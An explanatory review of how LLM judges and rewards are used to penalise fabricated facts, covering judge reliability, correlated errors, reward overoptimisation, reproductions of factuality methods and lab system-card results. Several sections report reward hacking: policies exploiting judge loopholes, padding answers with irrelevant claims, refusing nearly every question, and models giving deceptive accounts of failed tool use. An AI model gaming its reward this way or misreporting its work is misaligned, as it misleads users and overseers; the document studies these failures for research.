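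LMUnit, a judge with 72 billion parameters, had the best factuality score in the 2025 paper, at 87.2%. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.5%. These systems are now old, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which covers 188 tested models, lists the benchmark as a whole as not yet saturated.

The factuality score is a limited measure of how well a judge detects fabrication, for two reasons. First, the labels came from language models rather than people. Two models judged each answer, and the researchers kept it only if both gave the same verdict, with some spot checks by hand. This probably removed many of the hardest cases, and an error that both models made would have been kept as the correct label. Second, the test ranks four answers, so it doesn't measure how often a judge accepts false ones.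 A judge can put the accurate answer first and still give the other three high scores.

JudgeBench is another common test. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it as emphasising factual and logical correctness more than tests built on human preferences. That makes it more relevant to penalising fabricated facts, but a developer would still need to measure the two error rates on the policy's own answers.

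A newer judge is not necessarily a better one. Yang and colleagues tested four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model and four sizes of Qwen3. No MiniMax release reliably improved on the one before it. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a gain clearly greater than chance, and only on two of the datasets. The strongest judges still had simple biases. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 changed its verdict on 14.7% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. The datasets mostly test preferences and instruction-following, so these effects may be larger or smaller for factual checks.

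Updating a judge can improve one skill while damaging another. *VERA* (2026) describes a way of adapting judges with new training data. The adapted 8-billion-parameter judge did better than the original on RewardBench 2's factuality questions, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 81% to 50%. Retesting only the skill being improved would not have revealed this drop.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, have published software for finding such faults. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Judge Reliability Harness* that it takes an answer with a known correct verdict and makes altered copies. The judge's verdict should change if the alteration reverses the correct verdict, but not if it affects only layout, wording or length. The software also submits the same answer several times to check whether the verdict is stable.

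Dev and colleagues tested four judges, and none was reliable on all four benchmarks. Changes in layout often reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did. On records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the expected verdict on 94% of records edited to follow the rules but only 69% of those edited to break them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at catching violations than at recognising records that followed the rules. Each benchmark had only 10 to 16 items, which is enough to show that the method can find weaknesses but too few to rank the judges.

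### A judge that answers the wrong question

A judge can follow its instructions and still measure the wrong thing. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew one of his earlier findings for this reason. He had studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip, with false details planted in some agents' instructions. When every agent could read its teammates' messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 49% to 66%. He had originally concluded that false details were spreading from agent to agent.

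The judge may have been counting any statement that conflicted with the facts as a hallucination. An agent that wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" would then count as hallucinating, even though it had caught a teammate's mistake. Rodrigues could not recheck the original runs because he hadn't saved the agents' messages. He had saved the messages from a later version of the experiment, in which the first judge had reported a rise of 26.5 percentage points.

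Three judges from different companies relabelled 1,832 of these messages, recording for each fact whether the message asserted a wrong value or attributed it to someone else. Sharing messages raised the rate of wrong values by 20 points when Rodrigues counted every mention, but when he counted only assertions, the rate fell by 2 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Of 50 messages from teammates who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and none asserted it.

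Almost all of the original effect disappeared once the judges had the right question. However, people have not yet checked the new labels, and some later runs showed a small rise in assertions.

A user might ask when the baker Ada Brenn was born, and the policy might reply, "One website gives March, but her obituary says October." A judge that flags every false value would penalise this reply for mentioning March, so in training the policy would get a higher reward by leaving out the correction. The judge's instructions must therefore limit it to checking what the answer asserts. The labelled test set should include quotations, corrections and fiction to check that the judge can distinguish mentioning a false value from asserting it.

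### When fabrications are rare

As training makes false claims rarer, a growing share of the judge's warnings are mistakes. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims with a judge that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones.

| False claims | Correct warnings | Mistaken warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
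| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but the last row has 990 true claims that it could wrongly mark as false and only 10 false claims that it could catch.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, calculated the same effect for judges of AI agents that work with patient records. She took records of agents doing a task correctly and made 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as a dose ten times too large or a skipped laboratory test. Six judges then checked both versions for errors. If 1% of records contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right, rising to 63% if 5% of records did.

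The judge that best separates good records from bad ones overall may therefore not give the most trustworthy warnings. One of the weaker judges, gpt-oss 20B, caught 71% of the errors but wrongly flagged only about 1% of the correct records. If 1% of all records contained errors, roughly 40% of its warnings would be right, though this estimate is uncertain because the false-alarm rate is rounded.

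The rarity of false claims doesn't change the answering threshold, because the formula uses only the two error rates, but it does change what the policy can learn from penalties. Early in training, most penalties fall on false claims. Later, most may fall on true claims that the judge mistakes for false ones, and further training teaches the policy to avoid those. A developer can send flagged claims to a slower, more careful check before applying the penalty, which adds little work when few claims are flagged.

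The same study tested a kind of fabrication directly. In 60 of the faulty records, the agent reported a clinical value that contradicted the patient's record. This was the hardest error to detect. With the full record available, the six judges flagged these cases 49% of the time on average, compared with 84% for all errors. Ghafouri read 40 of the mistaken "safe" verdicts. In nine, the judge noted that the value contradicted the record but passed the work anyway. Clearer instructions about what counts as a failure might have helped these judges more than extra documents.

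### Why a panel helps less than it seems to

Taking the majority verdict of several judges can cancel out individual mistakes, but it helps less when the judges share mistakes, as language models often do because they learn from similar data. If three judges each erred 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would err only 2.8% of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The judges compared 1,133 pairs of answers with known labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that the judges always err together. For n judges with an average error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

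n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

For ten judges, this gives 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping, because with a correlation of 0.21 the result stays below 4.8 however many there are.

More capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time, only slightly more often than one of them alone.

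The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how often the majority is right. Adding weaker open models to a group of frontier judges raised the equivalent number to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right only 91.5% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also tried voting rules that discount judges with shared errors. When a procedure used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factual datasets to choose the best rule for that dataset, it chose an ordinary majority every time.

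Repeating one judge is even less useful. Yang and colleagues sampled the smallest Qwen3 model one, three and five times on each comparison, and its accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. Voting can also reduce the number of errors caught. On Ghafouri's misreported clinical values, the judges flagged 49% of the errors on average, but a majority vote flagged only 35%. When most judges miss the same error, the vote discards the correct warnings from the others.

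A second judge can still be useful if it handles only the cases where the first has low confidence. Liu and colleagues used their best decision model for most cases and passed its least confident ones to another model. On factual errors, invented facts and conflicts with a source, this matched or beat gpt-6-sol at between 1% and 3% of the cost. A simple vote among the same three models did worse. The approach depends on how well the first judge's confidence tracks its accuracy, so gpt-6-sol would be a poor choice for that role. It reported at least 90% confidence in 69% of its wrong verdicts.

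Combining judges with a different kind of check helped more. Ghafouri wrote fixed rules that compared each action with the patient's record. The rules alone caught 71% of the planted errors and the judges' majority vote caught 87%, but together they caught 97%.

### Why a good test score can fail in training

All of these tests use a fixed set of answers. In training, the policy changes its answers to raise its reward, and one way to do so is to write more of the false answers that the judge accepts.

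Suppose that 5% of a policy's false answers cite an invented source, and that the judge accepts 60% of those but only 2% of the other false answers. A test before training would find that the judge accepts about 5% of false answers, which looks excellent. But training rewards invented sources, so they become more common. Once half the false answers contain one, the same judge accepts 31% of false answers. If it also rejects 10% of true answers and the penalty is 1, the answering threshold falls from 53% to 32%.

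*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022), is the classic study of what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Having people score every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised policies against the imitations, the imitations' scores kept rising, but the original model's scores rose at first and later fell. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless something outside the training loop confirms it.

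Malik and colleagues found a related gap between reward models' test scores and their usefulness in training. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy. Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87, and the factuality section was the best predictor. When they used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, the scores identified the poor reward models but did not separate the decent ones from the good ones. Some of the highest-scoring models barely improved the policy, mainly, according to Malik and colleagues, because they were built on a different base model from the policy's. The researchers measured general ability, so the effect on fabrication is unknown.

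Knowing a judge's weaknesses also isn't enough to predict which ones a policy will learn to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) proposes predicting this by multiplying, for each type of bad answer, how often the starting policy writes it by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Training should reinforce the type with the highest product first, because it accumulates reward fastest.

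They tested this on mathematics problems, in 36 GRPO runs with seven judges that compared answers with a reference. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs. The type of answer it exploited first had the highest product in all 12, but the highest rate of wrong acceptance in only six. The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. In one comparison on hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, and a judge with 93.3% accuracy in one.

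The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. When the policy rarely finds the right answer, a bad answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, and GRPO then reinforces it strongly, just as it does a lucky guess. Questions about obscure facts are similar, because the policy rarely answers them correctly.

These results come from small models, and Lyu and colleagues had first taught the policy to produce the bad answers at low rates. Without this step, such answers were extremely rare, and the policy didn't exploit the judge within 300 training steps. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which weakness a policy will exploit first than of how often exploitation happens in ordinary training. In several runs, the prediction held only early in training, and a different type of bad answer later took over, usually one that the judge accepted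 more often.

To check a judge that penalises fabricated facts, a developer can have people label the answers that currently earn the highest rewards, along with a random sample. The high-reward answers show what training is about to reinforce, and the random sample shows how the overall error rates are changing. If people reject a growing share of the judge's highest-scoring answers, the developer should stop the run and repair the judge, even if the reward is still rising.

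## Checking whether the trained model invents less

Developers test whether training has made a model fabricate less by comparing it with the original on questions that neither saw in training. They need several metrics, because a model can improve on almost any single one without becoming more reliable.

### What to report together

The first three measures in the table apply to short questions with known answers, and the rest to long answers.

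| Measure | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy: right answers as a share of all questions | Falls if the model refuses questions it used to get right |
| Abstention rate | Shows whether fewer errors simply came from fewer answers |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | Shows how far to trust an answer, but can rise through refusals alone |
| Number of claims per answer | Shows whether the model became more precise by writing less |
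| Claim precision | Shows how much of the answer the evidence supports |
| Relevance: whether the claims address the question | Detects true statements added as padding |

KnowRL, which gives 1 point for a refusal and 2 for a right answer, shows the problem with a developer reporting only one of these. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) gave 500 SimpleQA questions to both the released KnowRL model and the model its developers had started from.

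| | Original model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 440 | 33 |
| Refusals | 51 | 465 |
| Overall accuracy | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |

KnowRL reported accuracy on attempted questions. That measure nearly tripled here, even though the trained model gave fewer right answers. With only 35 attempts, the rise could also be luck. A model that was still right 2% of the time would get at least two of 35 right in about 15% of such tests.

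The trained model invented far less. It gave 407 fewer wrong answers and only seven fewer right ones, a trade-off most users would accept. It had mostly learned to refuse, though the last row alone could suggest that it had learned more facts.

### Five methods in their original setups

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for making models more factual: KnowRL, FLAME, FactAlign, FAITH and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' S / (T + 1) reward, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO.

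FLAME first trains the model on its own answers, so that the examples don't contain facts it never learned, and then applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by accuracy. FactAlign labels answers and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable, and trains on these labels without pairing the answers. FAITH estimates from repeated answers whether the model knows a fact, writes the estimate into the prompt and trains the model with PPO.

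The researchers first followed each paper's own setup as closely as they could. None of the five reproduced in full.

| Method | What held up | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biographies were 2.6 points more accurate than after ordinary training (published: 5.6) | The claim that accuracy cost no helpfulness: a judge preferred its answers 37.7% of the time (published: 51.2%) |
| FactAlign | The released model scored 2.7 points higher than its base model | A newly trained version scored 2.6 points lower than its base model |
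| KnowRL | The released model's higher score | The score as a sign of better knowledge, since right answers fell |
| FactGRPO | Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on other factual prompts (published: 21.2 and 19.5) | The number of supported claims fell instead of rising |
| FAITH | Precision rose by 0.3 points (published: 1.2 for the same version) | The model never learned to refuse |

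FactAlign's released model has the best result in the study. On 190 prompts, it made 45 claims per answer, compared with 46 for its base model. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, while supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4. The scoring tool, SAFE, discards irrelevant claims, so padding is unlikely to explain the gain. The gain also persisted with Wikipedia as the evidence instead of a web search.

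They could not reproduce the gain when they trained a model themselves. Their version started from a smaller model and left out the general instruction data used in FactAlign's training. The FactAlign paper had found no gain without that data, so the labels for factual accuracy may not be enough on their own.

### The same five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested it on two sets of short questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, with GPT-4o as the judge. For long answers, they used biographies and Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions, and scored the answers with VeriScore. They also had a language model identify claims that didn't address the prompt, and recalculated precision without giving credit for them.

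The table shows the results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 490 biographies.

| Model | SimpleQA: right / wrong / abstained | Right among attempted | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision after relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4% / 15.4% / 81.2% | 18.1% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 3.2% / 11.7% / 85.1% | 21.5% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% / 15.5% / 81.3% | 17.1% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
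| KnowRL | 3.2% / 14.6% / 82.2% | 18.0% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% / 53.4% / 41.4% | 8.9% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% / 95.1% / 0% | 4.9% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FactGRPO and FAITH had the highest overall accuracy on SimpleQA. For every 1,000 questions, FactGRPO gave 18 more right answers than the original model, but also 380 more wrong ones. FAITH answered every question and was nearly always wrong. FLAME didn't get more questions right, but it had the highest accuracy on attempted questions because it declined more often.

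On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 percentage points of accuracy and FAITH about 25, while the other three stayed within two points of the original model. Across all four tests, only two improvements were statistically significant, and neither is convincing.

One was FAITH's precision on biographies after the relevance filter. Its biographies averaged 0.6 claims and about three words each, so they were of little use as biographies.

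The other was a gain of 0.017 for FactGRPO on F1@K, again after the filter. F1@K combines precision with completeness, and an answer counts as complete once it has K supported claims. The researchers had set K at 20 for biographies, the median number of claims in an earlier set of answers. Adding FactGRPO's newer answers to that set raised the median to 23, and with K at 23 the gain was no longer significant.

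In this experiment, the models changed mostly during supervised training, and the rewards used in the later preference training or reinforcement learning had very little effect. Supervised training cut FactGRPO's abstention rate on SimpleQA to 41.6%, and the rate barely changed afterwards. The same stage also cut FAITH's biographies from an average of 274 words to 3. For all the methods with a separate supervised stage, the later training changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 percentage points.

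### Satisfying the reward without better facts

Some of the rewards would favour the wrong behaviour even if training had more effect. Under FactGRPO's formula, a plain "I don't know" contains no claims and so earns 0 / (0 + 1) = 0. When asked about a humorist named Shaolin, one version of the model wrote that it had no information about him, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. The formula gave this answer 0.84. The full reward also includes a relevance term, but it adds at most 0.1, far too little to offset the reward for such padding.

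Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking and report that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. However, that is the low end of the 36% to 46% range for models that answered at length. FactGRPO's average reward also barely changed during the first training run. The formula clearly rewards padding, but these biographies don't show that training taught the model to pad. The evidence is less favourable to FactGRPO on Alpaca-Fact, where the relevance filter lowered its precision by 15 points, the most of any model.

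The policy could satisfy KnowRL's reward by refusing to answer. In four training runs that used either the settings in the released code or no preliminary supervised training, the policy ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. In a fifth run, with the settings and supervised training described in the paper, refusals stayed near 0.2%. The released code also had a formatting error that hid part of the reasoning from the fact checker, but fixing it didn't prevent the policy from refusing almost every question.

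FAITH's reward model counted an answer as right if the reference answer contained it. If the reference were "October 1921", for example, "1921" alone would pass. This made very short answers less likely to be marked wrong, although the supervised training on short reference answers is a more direct explanation for the three-word biographies.

Amatya and colleagues also scored each model's answers with the other methods' rewards. FLAME's reward gave higher scores to the original model's answers than to FLAME's. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards gave higher scores to FLAME's answers, although FLAME had not clearly outperformed the original model on any of the four tests. Rewards that are all meant to promote factual accuracy should agree more than this.

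### What the original developers could answer

The common benchmark arguably did not test the five methods at full strength. Amatya and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of updating the whole model. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number. They also trained each method only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

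Some changes also affected the ideas behind the methods. FLAME is supposed to train a model on its own answers, but the version on the common benchmark was trained on answers from a different model, Llama 2 70B. FAITH's full system includes a stage that corrects answers with retrieved documents, and its developers reported that this stage added about 10 points. The reproduction left this stage out because the necessary data was unavailable at the time.

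The choice of model may matter too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already abstained on 81% of SimpleQA questions, whereas KnowRL's original model refused only 10%. A method that mainly teaches abstention has less room to improve a model that abstains so often.

Amatya and colleagues contacted all five teams about differences between their papers and their released materials. Only FAITH's developers had replied by the time the study was published. They supplied the missing data and confirmed that one configuration file was lost. The study is therefore strong evidence that the published gains depend on details other researchers can't easily reproduce, but weaker evidence about what the methods could achieve with full training.

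### How reliable the measurements were

The scores were also uncertain. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims from the long answers without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They chose similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and both judged 24 of the 300 not to be claims. The two researchers agreed with each other on only 78% of claims (kappa 0.50). Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time (kappa 0.65).

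VeriScore's mistakes were lopsided. People confirmed 97% of the claims that it accepted but only 65% of its rejections. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. VeriScore gave the original model's biographies a precision of 35.1%. If 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones were really supported, the true figure would be

0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57

On the same assumptions, VeriScore rejected about 40% of the claims that the evidence supported. Used as a training reward, it would teach a policy to leave out many such claims. These figures are approximate because they come from a small sample and exclude the claims on which the two people disagreed.

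The relevance filter had a similar problem. People confirmed 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so it probably overestimated the amount of padding.

The choice of evidence made a larger difference than the choice of training method. Checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The switch also changed the ranking, moving FactGRPO from slightly below the original model to significantly above it.

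Other choices that are easy to overlook had large effects:

- Two VeriScore runs listed exactly the same claims for fewer than half of the answers.
- Replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the rest.
- FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when the researchers excluded them.

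A developer comparing two models should score both with the same judge, evidence and rules. Repeating the comparison with a second source of evidence also helps. If the ranking changes, the difference depends too much on the choice of evidence to count as an improvement.

### Rewarding references that exist

A narrower task allows a simpler check. For a Stanford course project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite publications that exist. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. On a test set of 47 references, the program accepted no false ones and rejected about 7.7% of the real ones.

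For an answer with N references, the reward was

(valid − 2 × invalid) / N − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

An answer with no references earned −1. Goyal trained the model with GRPO on questions about COVID-19, then tested it on four answers to each of 40 other medical questions. The share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of real references across the 160 answers rose from 168 to 287, while the average number of references per answer rose only from 7.2 to 7.7.

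Goyal also looked for signs that the model was gaming the reward. The model did not reuse the same real papers across questions, list more duplicates or crowd citations into single sentences. Answers improved on 30 of the 40 questions. Among answers that earned a positive reward, the average number of papers cited rose from 2.5 before training to 7.5 after. But only about three answers before training (1.9%) and four after (2.5%) earned a positive reward, so this comparison is weak evidence.

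Part of the change came from leaving out details. The share of references that gave a DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, fell from 54% to 14%. This makes sense because an invented DOI can point to the wrong paper. The reward required only that a cited paper exist, and the model also began citing better-known papers, which wasn't always helpful. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, it switched from a relevant study to papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

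Goyal gave answers without references a score of −1 to stop the model from avoiding the penalty by citing nothing. But if a share v of the references are valid, the main part of the reward is

v − 2(1 − v) = 3v − 2

which is above −1 only when v is more than one third. After training, v was 23.3% and the average reward was −1.31. The policy would have earned more by citing nothing. It apparently didn't discover this, and longer training or a different starting model could have had another outcome.

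The gain is modest, and more than three quarters of the references were still invented. An untrained model with 70 billion parameters invented a smaller share, 68.5%. Goyal also picked the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions that supplied the results, which tends to make them look better than they are. By the end of training, the share of invented references had risen back to 79.7%. Still, Goyal reports the number of references, checks for gaming and describes where relevance got worse, which makes the result easier to judge than a single score would.

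### What laboratories publish

AI laboratories train much larger models than the ones in these studies, and publish some test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the shares of right and wrong answers on SimpleQA without web access. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among attempted |
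|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini (its predecessor) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |

gpt-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, which is the largest change and the one Kalai and colleagues highlighted. The full-size model improved only slightly. Accuracy on attempted questions would have hidden a large difference between gpt-5-thinking-mini and GPT-4o. Both score 46%, but GPT-4o gave twice as many right answers and twice as many wrong ones.

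OpenAI used a language model with web access to look for factual errors in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. By this measure, the share of claims with errors was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *GPT-5 Is Here* gives rates of 4.8% and 22% for the two models and presents them as the 65% reduction. But a fall from 22% to 4.8% is a 78% reduction, so these figures must be for responses with a major error.

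When a model makes more claims per response, its error rate per claim can fall without reducing the share of responses that contain an error. The commentator thezvi writes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI found the later model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but that it also made many more claims. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are wrong and it makes 20 per response. About 64% of its responses then contain an error. If the error rate falls by 23% but the model makes 26 claims per response, the share is still about 64%.

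OpenAI also had people check claims that the GPT-5 grader had extracted, and they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. That is plausible, but the 75% is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no kappa and no separate rates for missed errors and false alarms.

To check long answers to public test prompts, o3 listed the relevant claims in each answer and looked them up with a web browser. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on these tests. It doesn't report how often humans agreed with o3's checks, although o3 was also one of the models being tested.

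The hallucination section of the most recent card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is less detailed. It covers a single test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. Conversations chosen because an older model failed may favour a newer one, as thezvi pointed out about the same kind of test for GPT-5.5. OpenAI presents the results in a chart, but the accompanying text doesn't include the error rates, the identity of the grader, how often the grader agreed with people, or how often Astra abstained. OpenAI publishes average answer lengths alongside the card's medical scores, because longer answers can earn more points, but doesn't do so for hallucinations.

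*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports uncertain answers separately from wrong ones. On a difficult set of questions in 12 languages, the model was wrong on 12.1% and unsure on 55.2%. That leaves 32.7% right, or 73% of the questions it attempted. In another test, it rejected 80% of false premises, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

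OpenAI has said more about how it trained GPT-5 not to make false claims about what the model had done. It gave the model tasks that it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting this. In a test with broken browsing tools, deceptive responses fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for gpt-5-thinking. When a question referred to a missing image, they fell from 87% to 9%.

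OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on its own knowledge, but it doesn't describe the reward, the penalty for a wrong answer or the credit for abstaining. The hallucination section of the Astra card doesn't describe any training against fabrication. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of either model's improvement came from penalising fabricated claims rather than from better knowledge, longer reasoning or web search.
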